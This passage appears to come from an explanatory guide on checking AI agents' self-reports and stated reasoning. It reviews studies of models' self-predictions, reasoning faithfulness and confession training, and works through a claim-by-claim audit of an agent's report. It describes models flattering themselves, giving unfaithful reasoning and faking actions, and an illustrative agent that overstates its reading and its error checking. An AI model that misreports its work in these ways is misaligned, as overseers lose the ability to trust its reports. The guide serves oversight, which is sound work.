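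Seeing its own past behaviour gave a model no special advantage in predicting what it would do. When the researchers showed models their own measured rates on other conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.19, compared with 0.28 when another model saw the same history. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which didn't require asking the model anything and had a correlation of 0.53.

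These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation was specific to each model with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between one model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the measurement noise. If r_pool were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The measured share was only about 0.04 for ability, because models do badly on much the same subjects, but about 0.97 for tests of whether agents follow policies. So the models did differ, but their self-descriptions mostly did not reflect the differences.

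The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model that expected 40% of AI agents to give in to pushback would typically predict about 25% for itself. When models saw the exact items, the gap was 0.09. On ability, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, though they had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate harmful behaviour.

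Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Their self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, and the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar did find a possible sign of self-knowledge. After they accounted for other models' behaviour, a model's self-predictions based on the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with what it did. Most of this correlation came from the evaluations of bias and pushback. It might reflect something the model knows about itself, or just a way of reading the items that the other models didn't share. For the long agent tasks, models saw only the opening situation, so some of their predictions may have been poor because a long interaction is hard to foresee.

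### A Barnum statement about AI assistants

A chatbot might describe itself by saying, "I try to be honest, but I may sometimes agree too readily with someone who sounds sure of their facts." This is fluent, modest and probably true, but it would also suit almost any other chatbot, so it closely resembles the Barnum statements in Forer's personality sketches.

Blandfort and Pawar in effect ran a mismatch control by comparing each model's predictions about itself with other models' behaviour. On the exact items, the predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others, so they matched other models almost as well as the model that made them.

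Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from their training text, and that nothing in training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. This would explain why different models give similar accounts of themselves, and why a model can give much the same account when asked twice even if that account is inaccurate.

An overseer who has just started using an agent also has no memory of its behaviour to compare with its description of itself. A general description may still help someone who has never used a chatbot, but it is much less useful for deciding which of two agents to trust with the repair list.

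### Whether stated reasons explain an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer may want to use that text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether the text is accurate by changing the reasoning or the question and seeing whether the answer changes.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 models. For general-purpose models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. By contrast, 74–88% of the steps from OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary on five of six tasks, and almost none was enough by itself to recover the answer. On the sixth, medical questions, only 24% were necessary.

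Written reasoning can be an important part of how a model reaches its answer, depending on the model and the task. An unnecessary step isn't always false, since several routes may lead to the same conclusion. Even when a step is necessary, it may leave out other things that influenced the answer.

A simpler test is to reverse the question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models could answer "Yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?", and give reasoning for each. If a model can give reasons for contradictory answers, those reasons can't explain why it chose one over the other. In the paper's own experiments, some reasoning also left out important parts of the decision, so nobody could have predicted the model's choice from it.

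Reasoning can also look responsible while leading to a misleading result. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to a given source. For one type of source, a Claude model argued in 65% of its reasoning texts that the source was misinformation, then produced output that was unfaithful to it. The model stated its objection openly, but someone who read the reasoning without the original instruction might not realise that the task was to report what the source said. GPT-4o's reasoning was mostly about the structure of the document and never mentioned the departure from it. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in about 81% of cases.

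### What models can report about themselves

Training can make models more forthcoming about their mistakes. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination:

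| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations (39.2 out of 42.1). It also confessed falsely in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. If an overseer accepted only answers without a confession, they would wrongly approve about 7% of the hallucinations, and d′ would be about 2.3. That is impressive for a method that doesn't need the source, though it can't catch mistakes the model doesn't detect.

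Blandfort and Pawar also mention more positive results from other researchers. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own responses, and took the models' success as evidence that they have privileged access to themselves. Lindsey, at Anthropic, reported that models had some ability to detect their own internal states, and that more capable models tended to be better at it.

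These findings are compatible with the poor self-reports in *Strangers to Themselves*. A confession is about one answer the model has just given, and Binder and colleagues' predictions were about single prompts, while a question such as "How often do you give in to pushback?" is about a habit across many situations. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predictions of the same kind, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their new self-descriptions partly described how they had behaved before it.

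### Checking a report claim by claim

An overseer can check a report in four steps:

1. List the atomic claims, keeping actions, results, reasons and self-descriptions apart.
2. Match each claim to a log, file or test that could show it to be false.
3. Mark the claims for which no record could exist.
4. Compare any self-description with a generic baseline, meaning what the model predicts for AI agents in general or how similar models have behaved.

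The log should come from software that the agent can't edit. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, 5 incidents involved steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent on the list had effectively erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. Still, logs can't always be trusted. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR analysis of another incident, in which at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked actions.

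Suppose the engineer asks an agent to go through the county's inspection reports and add any bridge with a cracked pier to the repair list. The agent returns this report:

"I read all 40 inspection reports and found nine bridges with cracked piers. I added all nine to the repair list and checked it for errors. I put the widest cracks first because they are the most urgent. I never change an inspection record without asking."

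| Claim | Where to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It read all 40 reports | File-access log | False: it opened 30 |
| Nine bridges have cracked piers | The inspection reports | Supported for those nine, but ten reports are unread |
| It added all nine to the list | The saved list | Supported |
| It checked the list for errors | Command log | Overstated: it only confirmed that the file opened |
| It put the widest cracks first | The saved list | Supported |
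| It did so because they are the most urgent | No possible record | Unknown |
| It never changes a record without asking | Change logs | No changes in this job, but that can't establish "never" |

The first claim matters most. Nine of the 30 reports that the agent opened mention a cracked pier. If the ten it didn't open are similar, about three more bridges should be on the list, and the chance that none of them belongs on it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The engineer should have someone read those ten before sending out crews. For the 30 reports the agent did open, the log shows only that it opened the files. In Smyth and colleagues' study, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines.

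The error check is like the "All clean" report in Yang and colleagues' study. The log contains a real command, but the command didn't check for errors. The engineer can run a proper check, for example by comparing each entry on the list with the crack width in the inspection report.

No log can show why the agent put the widest cracks first, but the engineer can test the reason it gave by swapping the crack widths of two bridges in a copy of the files and running the job again. If the order doesn't change, width probably didn't decide it. If the order does change, width matters, though the test can't show that urgency was the reason.

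To check the last claim, the engineer can describe the job in detail and ask the model how often a capable AI agent would change a record without asking. Suppose it predicts 12% for AI agents in general and 2% for itself. The 12% is the safer starting point, because the lower figure may only reflect models' usual tendency to predict better behavior for themselves. Change logs from this agent's earlier jobs would be better evidence than either prediction. Where direct measurements aren't possible, Blandfort and Pawar suggest using measurements from a similar model.

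A corrected report should still include the work the agent did: "I opened 30 of the 40 reports and added nine bridges with cracked piers to the repair list, widest cracks first. I haven't opened the other ten or checked the entries for errors." This version is about as long as the original, and the engineer can act on it.

Software can do much of the matching. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and their list of common reporting errors. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2% of the faithful ones. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims in the same records, it flagged 60% of the unfaithful claims and 4% of the faithful ones. The detector thus reduced the false approval rate from 40% to 13% and raised d′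 from about 2.0 to 3.1. Yang and colleagues caution that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

The detector was also sometimes too strict. In one case, an agent claimed that an installation had created a file. The installation normally creates that file, but the detector rejected the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. A person therefore still has to review what the detector flags, and to check the claims a decision depends on even when the detector flags nothing.
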